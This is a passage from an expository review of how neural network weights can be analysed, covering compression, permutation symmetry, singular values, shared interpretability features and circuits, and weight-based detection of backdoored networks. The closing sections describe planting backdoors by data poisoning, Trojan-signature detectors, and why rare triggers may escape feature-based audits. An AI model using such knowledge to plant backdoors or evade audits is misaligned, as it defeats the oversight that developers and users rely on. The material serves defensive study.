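Bravo and colleagues looked for smaller effects by treating groups of neighbouring exponents as single symbols. Grouping them in pairs saved 0.007 to 0.235 bits per exponent, and in fours 0.016 to 0.429 bits. Some of this saving may arise because typical weights are larger in some parts of a network than in others, so that one exponent partly predicts the next. Both tests only detect patterns among weights that are close together in the file, so they would miss relations between whole rows of a matrix, like those discussed below.

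The 10.5 bits of a weight are not directly comparable with the 3 to 4 bits that a Java token needs, because bits per weight depend heavily on the number format. By the figures of Hershcovitch and colleagues, a typical weight takes about 27 bits in a 32-bit format and about 10.7 in BF16. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports 4 to 5 bits for weights rounded to 8-bit integers and 0.6 to 1.0 for 4-bit integers. Developers often round weights in this way and still get a useful network, so many of the digits that a lossless compressor has to preserve matter little to what the network does. Code tokens cannot be rounded, so the fairer comparison is how much context helps with prediction, and for weights it hardly helps.

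Hershcovitch and colleagues found that the difference between two similar models compresses much better than either model alone. All the weights keep changing during training, but fewer bits change in each successive pass through the data. Weights are therefore easier to compress given a related network, much as a software project's code is easiest to predict from other code in the same project.

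### Hidden units have no fixed place

A weight's position carries so little information partly because most networks would work equally well with their parts in another order. One example is a network with two inputs, one output, and three hidden units (the units between input and output). The hidden units are ReLU units, so each replaces a negative result with zero.

| Hidden unit | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Weight to the output |
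|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | −1 | 5 | 3 |

For the inputs 4 and 1, the units produce 5, 6 and 1, and the output is 5 × 1 + 6 × (−2) + 1 × 3 = −4. If the file lists the units in the order C, A, B instead, the first column becomes −1, 2, 1 and the last becomes 3, 1, −2. The output is still −4 because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. This property is called permutation symmetry. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same argument for a hidden layer of any width.

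Three hidden units can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and a layer of 512 units in more than 10^1166. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that in a network with several hidden layers, the numbers for the separate layers are multiplied together. Weights in ReLU networks can also be rescaled without changing the network's behaviour. For example, if unit A has incoming weights of 2 and −3 and an outgoing weight of 1, the incoming weights can be doubled to 4 and −6 and the outgoing weight halved to 0.5. Any other positive factor also works. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), linear residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and sparse networks, in which many connections are missing, can break the symmetry between hidden units.

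Code has equivalent forms too, but programmers mostly choose the same one, such as `i + 1` instead of `1 + i`. Training, however, usually starts from random weights, which makes every order of the units equally likely, so two separate runs will generally put similar units in different places. Row 212 therefore has no meaning outside one network, whereas a name such as `length` suggests much the same thing in any program.

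An auditor who wants to compare networks can get around this in two ways. One is to line up the units first. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) describes systems that do this with Git Re-Basin, a method that approximately matches one network's units to those of a reference network. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) explains a conjecture that good networks are connected once their units are aligned, so that mixtures of two aligned networks would also work well. If so, separately trained networks are more alike than a direct comparison of their weights would show. Copies fine-tuned from the same network don't need aligning, because they start with their units in the same order.

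The other way is to use quantities that don't depend on the order, such as the average size of a layer's weights. Singular values are the most informative of these that researchers have studied in detail.

### What a random matrix predicts

A layer's weights form a matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another and stretches some inputs more than others. Its singular values are the amounts of stretching along a particular set of perpendicular directions, called its singular vectors. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Reordering the hidden units only reorders the rows or columns of a matrix, so the singular values stay the same.

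Random matrices have predictable singular values. If a matrix has *n* rows and *m* columns, with *m* no larger than *n*, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, nearly all the singular values lie between

σ(√*n* − √*m*) and σ(√*n* + √*m*).

The singular values of a matrix of independent random weights with standard deviation σ fall within predictable limits and follow the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. For a 512 by 512 matrix, the limits are 0 and about 45σ. Adding 0.2σ to half the weights in each row and subtracting 0.2σ from the other half, with the same pattern of pluses and minuses in every row, changes each weight by only a fifth of its typical size and barely moves the exponent statistics. But it raises one singular value to more than 100σ, over twice the random limit. Singular values can therefore reveal a pattern spread over a whole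 matrix that a file compressor would miss.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used these predictions to test how much of a trained network still looks random. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, and also examined larger published networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. They made several comparisons:

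- **Spread.** In a 512 by 512 layer, most singular values after training still fitted a Marchenko-Pastur curve with similar parameters to the one before training. A few were larger than any in the random matrix.
- **Spacing.** Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix are rarely very close together. The spacings in the trained networks fitted the random prediction in all 22 layers tested, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.99. A p-value below 0.05 would have counted as a departure.
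- **Direction.** The entries of a random matrix's singular vectors should look normally distributed. Most did, but those belonging to the largest singular values did not.

Thamm and colleagues concluded that most of each matrix remains random and that the learned information is in a few large singular values and their vectors. This is well supported for the image classifiers, but the method can miss things a network has learned. For example, if one network learns to copy another whose weights are random, even a perfect copy will look random.

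A less artificial example came from "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. The lazy network classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% for an ordinarily trained one and 10% for guessing, yet its weights matched the predictions for random weights on every test. Subtracting the starting weights from the final ones left random noise and a simple pattern with few dimensions. The researchers could find the learned part this way, but an outside auditor will often not have the starting weights.

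Learned information may also lie outside the largest singular values. When Thamm and colleagues made the weights move further than usual during training, the vectors of the smallest singular values also departed from randomness. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, makes a similar case for transformers.

### Judging a network by its singular values

If learning affects the largest singular values, their distribution might show how well a network has learned. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested this on hundreds of publicly available models, using only their weights. Some of the measures they used were norms, which describe the overall size of a weight matrix, such as the sum of its squared singular values. The norms correlated with the reported test accuracy of well-trained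 models, but often did not distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones.

Their other measures came from a theory that training produces heavy tails, meaning that very large singular values are more common than in an ordinary random matrix. In the theory, the frequency of a squared singular value *u* follows a power law, *u*^(−α), and the researchers estimate α for each layer. One measure is α times the logarithm of the largest *u*, averaged over the layers. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that these measures predict quality well among models of the same group.

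Thamm and colleagues disputed the power law. They tested it on eight weight matrices and could statistically reject it for six, and they regarded α as a rough description of a distribution rather than a real property of it. The theory had already allowed for a power law that is cut off at large values, and they found that this form fitted one network better than a plain power law. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) likewise notes that the cut-off form can describe weight matrices more informatively. The dispute matters less for prediction than for theory, because a score can rank models correctly even if the formula behind it is wrong. Similarly, the *z* scores of bug finders can usefully rank reports even though copied code breaks the assumptions behind them.

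Wilson and colleagues accept that the earlier measures lacked a rigorous justification and try to supply one. They derive a score, which should be lower for better networks, from the last layer alone. When they set its one adjustable constant to the best value, the score depends only on

½ log(average of the squared singular values / geometric mean of the squared singular values).

If the squared singular values are 4 and 4, their arithmetic and geometric means are both 4, and the logarithm of the ratio of the means is zero. If they are 7 and 1, the arithmetic mean is still 4 but the geometric mean is √7, or about 2.6, so the score is higher. Wilson and colleagues report that their score tracks test accuracy across image classifiers and two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5.

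The derivation assumes that the network fits its training data exactly, and Wilson and colleagues note that large language models usually do not. For those models, the evidence is therefore the correlation rather than the theory. Larger models in a family tend to be more accurate, so a score that only reflected size would correlate with accuracy too. But size cannot explain why the score also follows the test error of a single network during training.

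### Reading a network's history from its weights

Other researchers train a program to learn which statistics matter. They first build a model zoo, a large population of networks trained under recorded conditions. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner and colleagues used 120,000 small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, trained on four standard datasets. They summarised each layer's weights with simple statistics, which do not depend on the order of the units, and trained a predictor to estimate each network's test accuracy from these statistics. *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling* (2022) identifies the predictor as a gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

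The predictions had an R² above 0.98, so they left less than 2% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. If the accuracies in the population had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the typical error would be about 10 × √0.02, or 1.4 points. That is small enough to identify networks that trained badly but too large to choose reliably among networks that differ by a single point. A high R² partly reflects how much accuracy varies across the population. The predictor could also rank networks trained on a dataset it had not seen, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of the four datasets.

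In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 networks with different datasets, optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights during training) and architectures. They saved about 20 snapshots of each network's weights, 320,000 in total. They then trained classifiers to predict these settings from the weights, and used the classifiers to investigate how strong the traces of each setting are, which parts of a network they appear in, and at what stage of training.

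*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that have not finished training. It predicts a network's final accuracy from its current weights and, if available, earlier ones.

These studies are the closest parallel so far to bug finders that learn from a corpus. The zoo serves as the corpus and the recorded settings as the labels. In principle, "contains a backdoor" could be a label too. But the researchers made the zoo themselves. Bug detectors trained on bugs that their makers had inserted did much worse on real bugs, and a predictor trained on small image classifiers may likewise fail on a large language model from somewhere else.

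### Can a model learn to write weights?

Language models can write new functions that work, which shows that they have captured the regularity of code. Researchers have applied the same test to weights by training generative models, of the kinds that produce images, on collections of saved networks and using them to generate weights for new networks.

Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, examined four generative models of network weights and found that they mostly memorised. The weights the models produced were copies of networks in the training set or, at best, simple interpolations between them. The models also did no better than simple ways of getting a network that is both good and different from those in the training set, such as adding noise to a trained network's weights or averaging several networks.

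Zeng and colleagues changed factors linked to memorisation in image generators, and also tried data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered copies. Neither helped much. Their finding applies to the four methods they tested, and doesn't prove that weights have no regularity a generator could learn. Generating weights is much harder than predicting accuracy, because thousands or millions of weights have to work together, while an accuracy prediction is a single number.

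Newer methods take more account of permutation symmetry. Some first align the networks in the training set. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* instead proposes a generator for which the order of units makes no difference. The paper also notes that methods that learn from checkpoints fine-tuned from one pretrained network depend on having closely related networks, so they are hard to apply to independently trained ones.

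The question was still open in 2026. *Position* (2026) argues for treating saved networks as a type of data, like images or text, and calls for tests of whether generated weights are new "beyond retrieval or interpolation". Because the paper supports the approach, its call for these tests suggests that good accuracy alone has not settled the matter.

### What was there before training

One way to test whether a regularity reflects learning is to ask whether an untrained network would have it too. An untrained network would also have low exponent entropy, so by this test it is not a sign of learning, although researchers have proposed explanations that involve training. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute it to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data. They argue that the noise in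 these adjustments gives the weights a heavy-tailed distribution, and that such distributions have low exponent entropy.

The theory seems unnecessary, because untrained random numbers also have low exponent entropy. It also seems inaccurate, because for normally distributed weights the formula of Yang and colleagues gives about 1.8 bits, well below the 2.545 bits that Zhu and colleagues calculated for that case.

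Bravo and colleagues also suspect that the optimiser contributes to the low entropy of the exponents. They trained four kinds of network from random weights for 1,000 steps with four optimisers. Adam raised the entropy more than the others in the simple network and the two transformers, while AdamW and Muon left it relatively stable. The choice of optimiser therefore affects the exponents, but the experiment covers only early training, and an optimiser that raises the entropy can't explain why it is low.

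The other regularities sort as follows.

| Regularity | In an untrained network? | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Few exponents cover most weights | Yes | Number format and similar sizes of weights |
| Hidden units can change places | Yes | Architecture |
| Most singular values fit a random matrix | Yes | Random starting weights |
| A few large singular values do not fit | No | Training data, and how far training moves the weights |
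| Layer statistics that predict accuracy | No | Optimiser, other settings and data together |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. A predictor may detect that a network has learned a useful rule, or only that its training settings usually give good results. Either would produce a high R², but only the first would give an auditor information about what the network has learned.

The large singular values are the clearest trace of learning. A bug finder treats exceptions in code as suspect because most cases are correct, but in the weights that Thamm and colleagues studied, the common pattern is noise from the random initialization, and the exceptions, the large singular values, contain what the network has learned. An auditor who flagged every departure from randomness would therefore flag the network's ordinary abilities along with anything planted in it.

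## Recurring features and circuits inside trained networks

Large singular values indicate where a network has learned something, but not what it has learned. Bug finders work with units that have a meaning, such as a call to `lock` or a check for null, and an auditor would need similar units inside a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, look for features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the input. They also look for circuits, which are sets of features and the weights between them that carry out a computation. A circuit that recurs across many networks would be the closest equivalent to an idiom in code.

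### Weights as a compiled program

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared this work with reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the compiled instructions, the network's architecture to the processor, and the activations to the program's memory. Reverse engineers usually have no variable names, so they have to work out which parts of memory hold a variable and what each variable stands for. A weight of 0.7 between two units means little unless we know what the units represent, just as `y = x + 5` means little unless we know what *x* and *y* are.

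A programmer can understand a large program even though nobody can try it on every input, because the code is a finite description of what it does on all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description, which gives some reason to hope that people can understand networks in the same way. Olah expects reading the weights to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

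Most bytes of a program's memory hold a single thing, partly because this suits the hardware, and this makes programs easier to decode. Olah argues that functions such as ReLU, which act on each unit separately, similarly encourage a network to give each feature its own unit. The comparison is imperfect, because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. It is also weaker as a guide to regularity, because a compiled program usually began as text written by a person who had its variables in mind. A network has no such source text, so there may be no list of variables to recover.

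### From activations to features

One proposed cause of polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose two units have to represent three features, "the text is French", "a quotation is open" and "this is a number". The network could use the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. All three features change the first unit, so it doesn't correspond to any one of them.

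If only the quotation feature is present, with strength 2, the activations are about (−1, 1.73). To read each feature, we multiply the activations by its direction, add the products, and replace negative results with zero. This correctly gives 0 for French, 2 for the quotation and 0 for the number. If French and the quotation are both present with strength 2, the readings are 1, 1 and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. If all three are present with strength 2, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and we can't recover any of them. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once.

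A sparse autoencoder uses this fact to find the directions. It is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into a long list of feature strengths, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x* from that list. In the version that Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, build on, the rebuilt activations are

*x̂* = *W*_dec · TopK(ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*) + *b*_lat)) + *b*

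*W*_enc and *W*_dec are the encoder and decoder weights, *b* and *b*_lat are constants, and TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026), for example, the list has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time. Researchers then look at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and describe what those passages have in common, often with a language model's help.

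These features could play the role of tokens in code, because they come from a fixed list, only a few occur at each point, and many have a recognisable meaning. An auditor could therefore count to find which features usually occur together, much as PR-Miner does for functions.

A programming language's grammar fixes its tokens, but the features found in a network depend on the autoencoder used to find them. Ognev and colleagues note that separately trained autoencoders disagree on most features, even when only the random starting weights differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that do recur carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and to predict the next token. The others differ from run to run but lie within the same low-dimensional subspaces. This makes the disagreement less serious,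 but it still affects counts of individual features. KillBadCode's results similarly depended on how it split code into tokens.

### Units that recur across networks

The universality hypothesis is the idea that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, trace it to a 2020 article by Olah and others, who called it speculative. If it is true, researchers could make a "periodic table" of circuits and look up the parts of each new network in it.

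The induction head is the best-known candidate for a recurring component in language models. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. If a story has mentioned "Mr Pettigrew" once, the head raises the probability of "Pettigrew" the next time "Mr" appears. Tu, Su and Devanbu designed a cache that does much the same for code, whereas transformers develop induction heads in training. Gurnee and colleagues list these heads among the components that earlier work had found in many language models. Text is repetitive, so almost any network trained to predict it would benefit from such a head, which may be why the head recurs.

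Gurnee and colleagues tested universality for individual neurons (hidden units) in five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens, which makes the order of the neurons irrelevant. With so many candidates, some would match well by chance, so they subtracted the correlation they got from random mixtures of neurons. If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and the random mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.6.

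In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in a Pythia model and about 4% in GPT-2 small. The threshold is arbitrary, but the conditions were as favourable as possible for finding matching neurons, since the models differed only in their random seeds.

The few neurons that recur are unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a particular word, others to medical text or to a comma just before the current token. For 18 letters of the alphabet, a neuron responds to the letter and, more weakly, to words that begin with it. Recurring neurons also tend to have larger weights than others in their layer and a strongly negative bias, which keeps them inactive most of the time. Someone with only one network could therefore use the weights to guess which neurons are likely to recur. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five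 GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of such neurons still recurred at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

Trained networks resemble one another more in how they organise a task than in the individual neurons that carry it out. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that make a related group of words more likely become common after about the middle layer. Near the final layer, neurons that make such groups less likely outnumber them. The Pythia models show largely the same pattern.

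### Same arithmetic, different algorithms

Arithmetic is a useful test of whether circuits recur, because researchers know exactly what a network has to compute. One common task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that they had learned more than one method. The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and others had already described, places each number on a circle and adds the angles. Modulo 12, for example, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

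The Pizza algorithm uses the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. Pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, 0 and 1, 10 and 3, and 5 and 8 all add up to 1. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 15°, and that of the third lies opposite, at 195°. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. In one trained network, a single circle gave the right answer 33% of the time and three circles gave it 91%.

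Which algorithm appeared depended on the network's width and on how much it could use attention. The Clock was more common with full attention, and the Pizza was more common when attention was reduced to a plain sum. Some networks seemed to use both. Many used neither in a clean form, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged their numbers in near-perfect circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other arrangements, such as lines and more complicated curves, for later study.

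Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, widened the test to other operations, including combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. They concluded that all their networks used one general method, in which the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and reads the answer from the product. Several sets of matrices work, and which ones a network learned varied with its random starting weights. Fifty networks trained on rearrangements of five objects most often learned two particular sets, but some learned others, and some learned more than two. The researchers called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, in which they share the same features and circuits.

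Researchers disagree even about the general method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and others analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found that they used a different algorithm. People reading a piece of code sometimes disagree about what it does, but they can usually settle the question by tracing the code. Here the researchers knew the task completely and had networks small enough to examine in full, yet they still described the networks differently.

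McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and similar circuits are versions of one more abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one find a number from its remainders, each of which narrows the possibilities. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. On their account, each neuron approximately narrows down the answer in this way, and the network combines the results.

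The theory predicts how many differently ordered circles a network needs. If the orders are random, the formula implies that four circles are enough for addition modulo 59 to have at least an even chance of putting the right answer's score ahead of every wrong one by a 10% margin, and six are enough for addition modulo 590. The number of circles that McCracken and colleagues observed in trained networks did grow slowly with the modulus, as predicted. The result makes universality more plausible, but at a level of description that is less useful to an auditor. Two programs can search a graph in the same order, one using a list and the other a queue, and have quite different compiled instructions. A tool that compares weights would detect such differences between networks.

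### One dictionary for several language models

Two studies from 2026 tested whether large language models share features even if their neurons and circuits differ. Ognev and colleagues trained one autoencoder on four language models from different families (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), each with about a billion weights. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same numbered list of features. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of text that were identical in all four.

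The shared list rebuilt the models' activations almost as well as separate lists did, explaining about 80% of the variance compared with 83%. In a similar experiment, Kim, Mun and Han found that a shared autoencoder kept 93.8% to 98.8% of the usefulness of separate ones. Ognev and colleagues also compared how the four models used the features:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Features that all four models select for the same text, out of 128 each | 59 on average |
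| Correlation between two models in a feature's strength | 0.79 for the median feature |
| Correlation between two models in how clearly a description fits a feature | 0.91–0.93 |
| Correlation between two models in scores for a feature's effect on the output | 0.48 |

The features are therefore much more alike across models in what they respond to than in what they do. Ognev and colleagues say that what each model computes with the shared features is partly specific to that model.

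Part of the agreement comes from the training procedure, which rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding one model's activations from another's features. To test for this, the researchers froze the list of features and attached new models, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. Hunyuan-1.8B, which another company released after the list was made, did about as well with this list as with its own autoencoder. This is stronger evidence, but it is not fully independent, because the new encoder still learns to select the features that the original models select for the same text.

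The models also processed the same English web pages, and features that described the text well would help reconstruct any model's activations on that text. Still, features from one model explained about 75% of the variance in another's activations, compared with 80% for the second model's own features. Models of code transferred much less well from one Java project to another.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) applies such a list to auditing, so that auditors could describe each feature once and reuse the description for many models. But the list is far from a complete vocabulary. Only about 11% of the shared features' descriptions were clear enough to pass the researchers' test, and the separate autoencoders did no better, with 4% to 10%. All the models tested were small, and the largest models may differ more.

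For an auditor, networks therefore have a partial counterpart to code's tokens and a much weaker counterpart to its idioms. An idiom is useful because the same steps serve the same purpose wherever they occur. There is evidence that language models share many features, but not that they usually connect those features in the same way. A rule learned from one group of models, such as "feature A normally feeds feature B", might therefore fail in another group even when nothing is wrong.

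### Training networks to be readable

Developers could also impose regularity on a network during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI kept only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

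The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how easy the models were to interpret, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while keeping its error below a fixed limit. They froze each removed part at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

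The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

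Researchers used their explanation of one circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit decides whether to close one or two levels of a list by detecting opening brackets and averaging the result over all the preceding text. If each bracket counts as 1, two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100 tokens, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket averages over 10 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail to close both levels of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method. This is better evidence of a shared circuit than similar activations are, because it concerns what the networks do.

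Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of non-zero weights have smaller circuits and make better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models as capable as the best ones.

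They suggest instead training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the activations of the two. In early tests, changing the "type of quotation mark" feature in the sparse model and translating the change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. The sparse model could be limited to a narrow area that matters for safety, such as deception.

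*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary comparison model.

Weight sparsity resembles the coding standards that keep programs analysable, such as Astrée's limits on C programs or the avoidance of `goto`. These rules make programming somewhat less convenient, but the programs can still do the same jobs at a similar speed. Avoiding `goto` also guarantees a bound on treewidth, whereas nobody has proved a similar bound on the size of circuits in sparse networks. The bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, not counting those of some of its components, which have another 1,217. Good coding style also helps the people who write the code, while developers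 of sparse networks give up a lot mainly for the benefit of people who inspect the networks.

### Are the features faithful to the computation?

An extracted feature or circuit is a simplified account of the network and may leave out or distort part of its computation. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the efficacy of autoencoders as still debated. The separate autoencoders of Ognev and colleagues left about 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained. When the researchers replaced a model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, its predictions kept about 96% of the advantage that the real activations had over a constant average. This is a good result on ordinary text, but the figure would hardly change if the autoencoders missed a planted behaviour that almost never occurs.

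Gao and colleagues argue that circuits made of autoencoder features may reflect the researchers' chosen method as well as the network's own mechanism, because each feature hides a calculation that people only partly understand. Circuits in sparse networks avoid this problem because they consist of the network's actual weights, but they have other limitations. Freezing parts of the network at their average activation is an imperfect test of a circuit, and the researchers think full confidence would require a stricter one. Some features carry information in how strongly they are active, so knowing when a feature is active does not fully explain it. Results on 20 simple tasks may not carry over to harder ones, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

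Rare behaviour is the hardest case for an auditor. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found have little effect on average, and most respond to particular rare strings of text. A backdoor's trigger may be such a string, so a feature for it could appear in one autoencoder and not in another. The usual measures of importance would also rank that feature near the bottom.

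## Detecting a tampered or fine-tuned network from its weights

An auditor who doesn't understand a network's features may still be able to notice that somebody has tampered with it, much as a bug finder can flag a deviant line of code without any information about its purpose. To do this, the auditor needs to compare the weights with those in other parts of the network, in other networks, or in an earlier version of the same network. Researchers have tried all three comparisons, mostly on networks in which they had planted backdoors themselves.

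Attackers usually plant a backdoor, including in models of code, by poisoning the training data. Suppose an attacker adds a small yellow square to some pictures of every kind of traffic sign and labels them all "speed limit 80". The trained network still recognises ordinary signs, but it classifies any sign with the square as "speed limit 80". The class the attacker chose is called the target class.

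### A class that stands out from the others

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked for traces of such backdoors in the last layer of image classifiers. This layer has one row of weights for each class. Each row produces its class's score, and the network picks the class with the highest score. When the network trains on an image, each row changes as follows:

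change in row *i* = η × (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × *a*

Here *a* is the list of activations, *y*ᵢ is 1 if the image's label is class *i* and 0 otherwise, *p*ᵢ is the network's probability for class *i*, and η is a small step size. Suppose *a* is (2, 0, 1), the label is class 1, the network's probabilities for the three classes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and η is 0.1. Row 1 then changes by (0.08, 0, 0.04), row 2 by (−0.06, 0, −0.03) and row 3 by (−0.02, 0, −0.01).

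In most image classifiers these activations come from ReLU units and are never negative, so an image can raise weights only in the row of its own label. Images with the trigger come from every class but all have the target label, so they raise the target row's weights for the activations typical of every class. Fields and colleagues therefore expected the target row to have an unusually high average weight.

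They measured this with Dixon's Q, a statistic for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

*Q* = (largest average − second largest average) / (largest average − smallest average)

Suppose a network has eight classes, and the average weights of seven rows range from −0.020 to −0.010, while the eighth row's average is 0.010. *Q* is 0.020/0.030, or 0.67. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 marks an outlier at 90% confidence, so the network probably has a backdoor that targets the eighth class.

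Fields and colleagues tested 502 clean and 174 backdoored networks from TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agencies. Some of the triggers were small coloured polygons, and others were photo filters applied to the whole image. A higher threshold for *Q* gives fewer false alarms but misses more backdoors:

| Trigger | Clean networks flagged | Backdoored networks missed |
|---|---|---|
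| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |

The paper's headline result, 98% of backdoored networks detected with under 4% false alarms, applies only to polygon triggers. For filter triggers, the text reports a 2% miss rate and a 9% false-alarm rate, but the table gives 16.3% for false alarms, which fits the other figures better. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the scores of the same networks, so the error rates are probably somewhat too low.

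The other classes serve as the majority here, much as the other callers of a function do for Engler and colleagues. The auditor needs no clean copy of the network and no data, but a collection of networks known to be clean or backdoored helps in choosing the threshold, because the normal variation between rows differs between architectures and datasets.

Detection failed on a network that estimates people's ages. As in the other networks, the backdoor had raised the target row's average, while the other rows' averages had fallen. But the target row had started unusually low, so it did not stand out, and the change was visible only by comparison with a clean version of the network.

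Ordinary training can also make classes differ, for example when some have more examples than others. Fields and colleagues tested this on a set of German traffic signs that has 210 training pictures for one class and 2,250 for another. The target row stood out whichever of these two classes was the target, and the clean networks had no notable outlier, so the signature doesn't just reflect the number of examples. The method would probably still miss most flaws that training produces by accident. A network that labels any grassy picture "cow" learned to do so from pictures of cows, so nothing has pushed its "cow" row towards the activations of every other class.

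### No such signature in language models of code

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signature in models that detect either whether a piece of C or C++ code is vulnerable or whether two pieces of Java code are copies of each other. The trigger was a statement with no effect or a renamed variable, and it made the models output "safe" in the first task and "copy" in the second. They fine-tuned nine pretrained models on data that was 2% to 5% poisoned, then plotted the distribution of last-layer weights for each of the two outputs.

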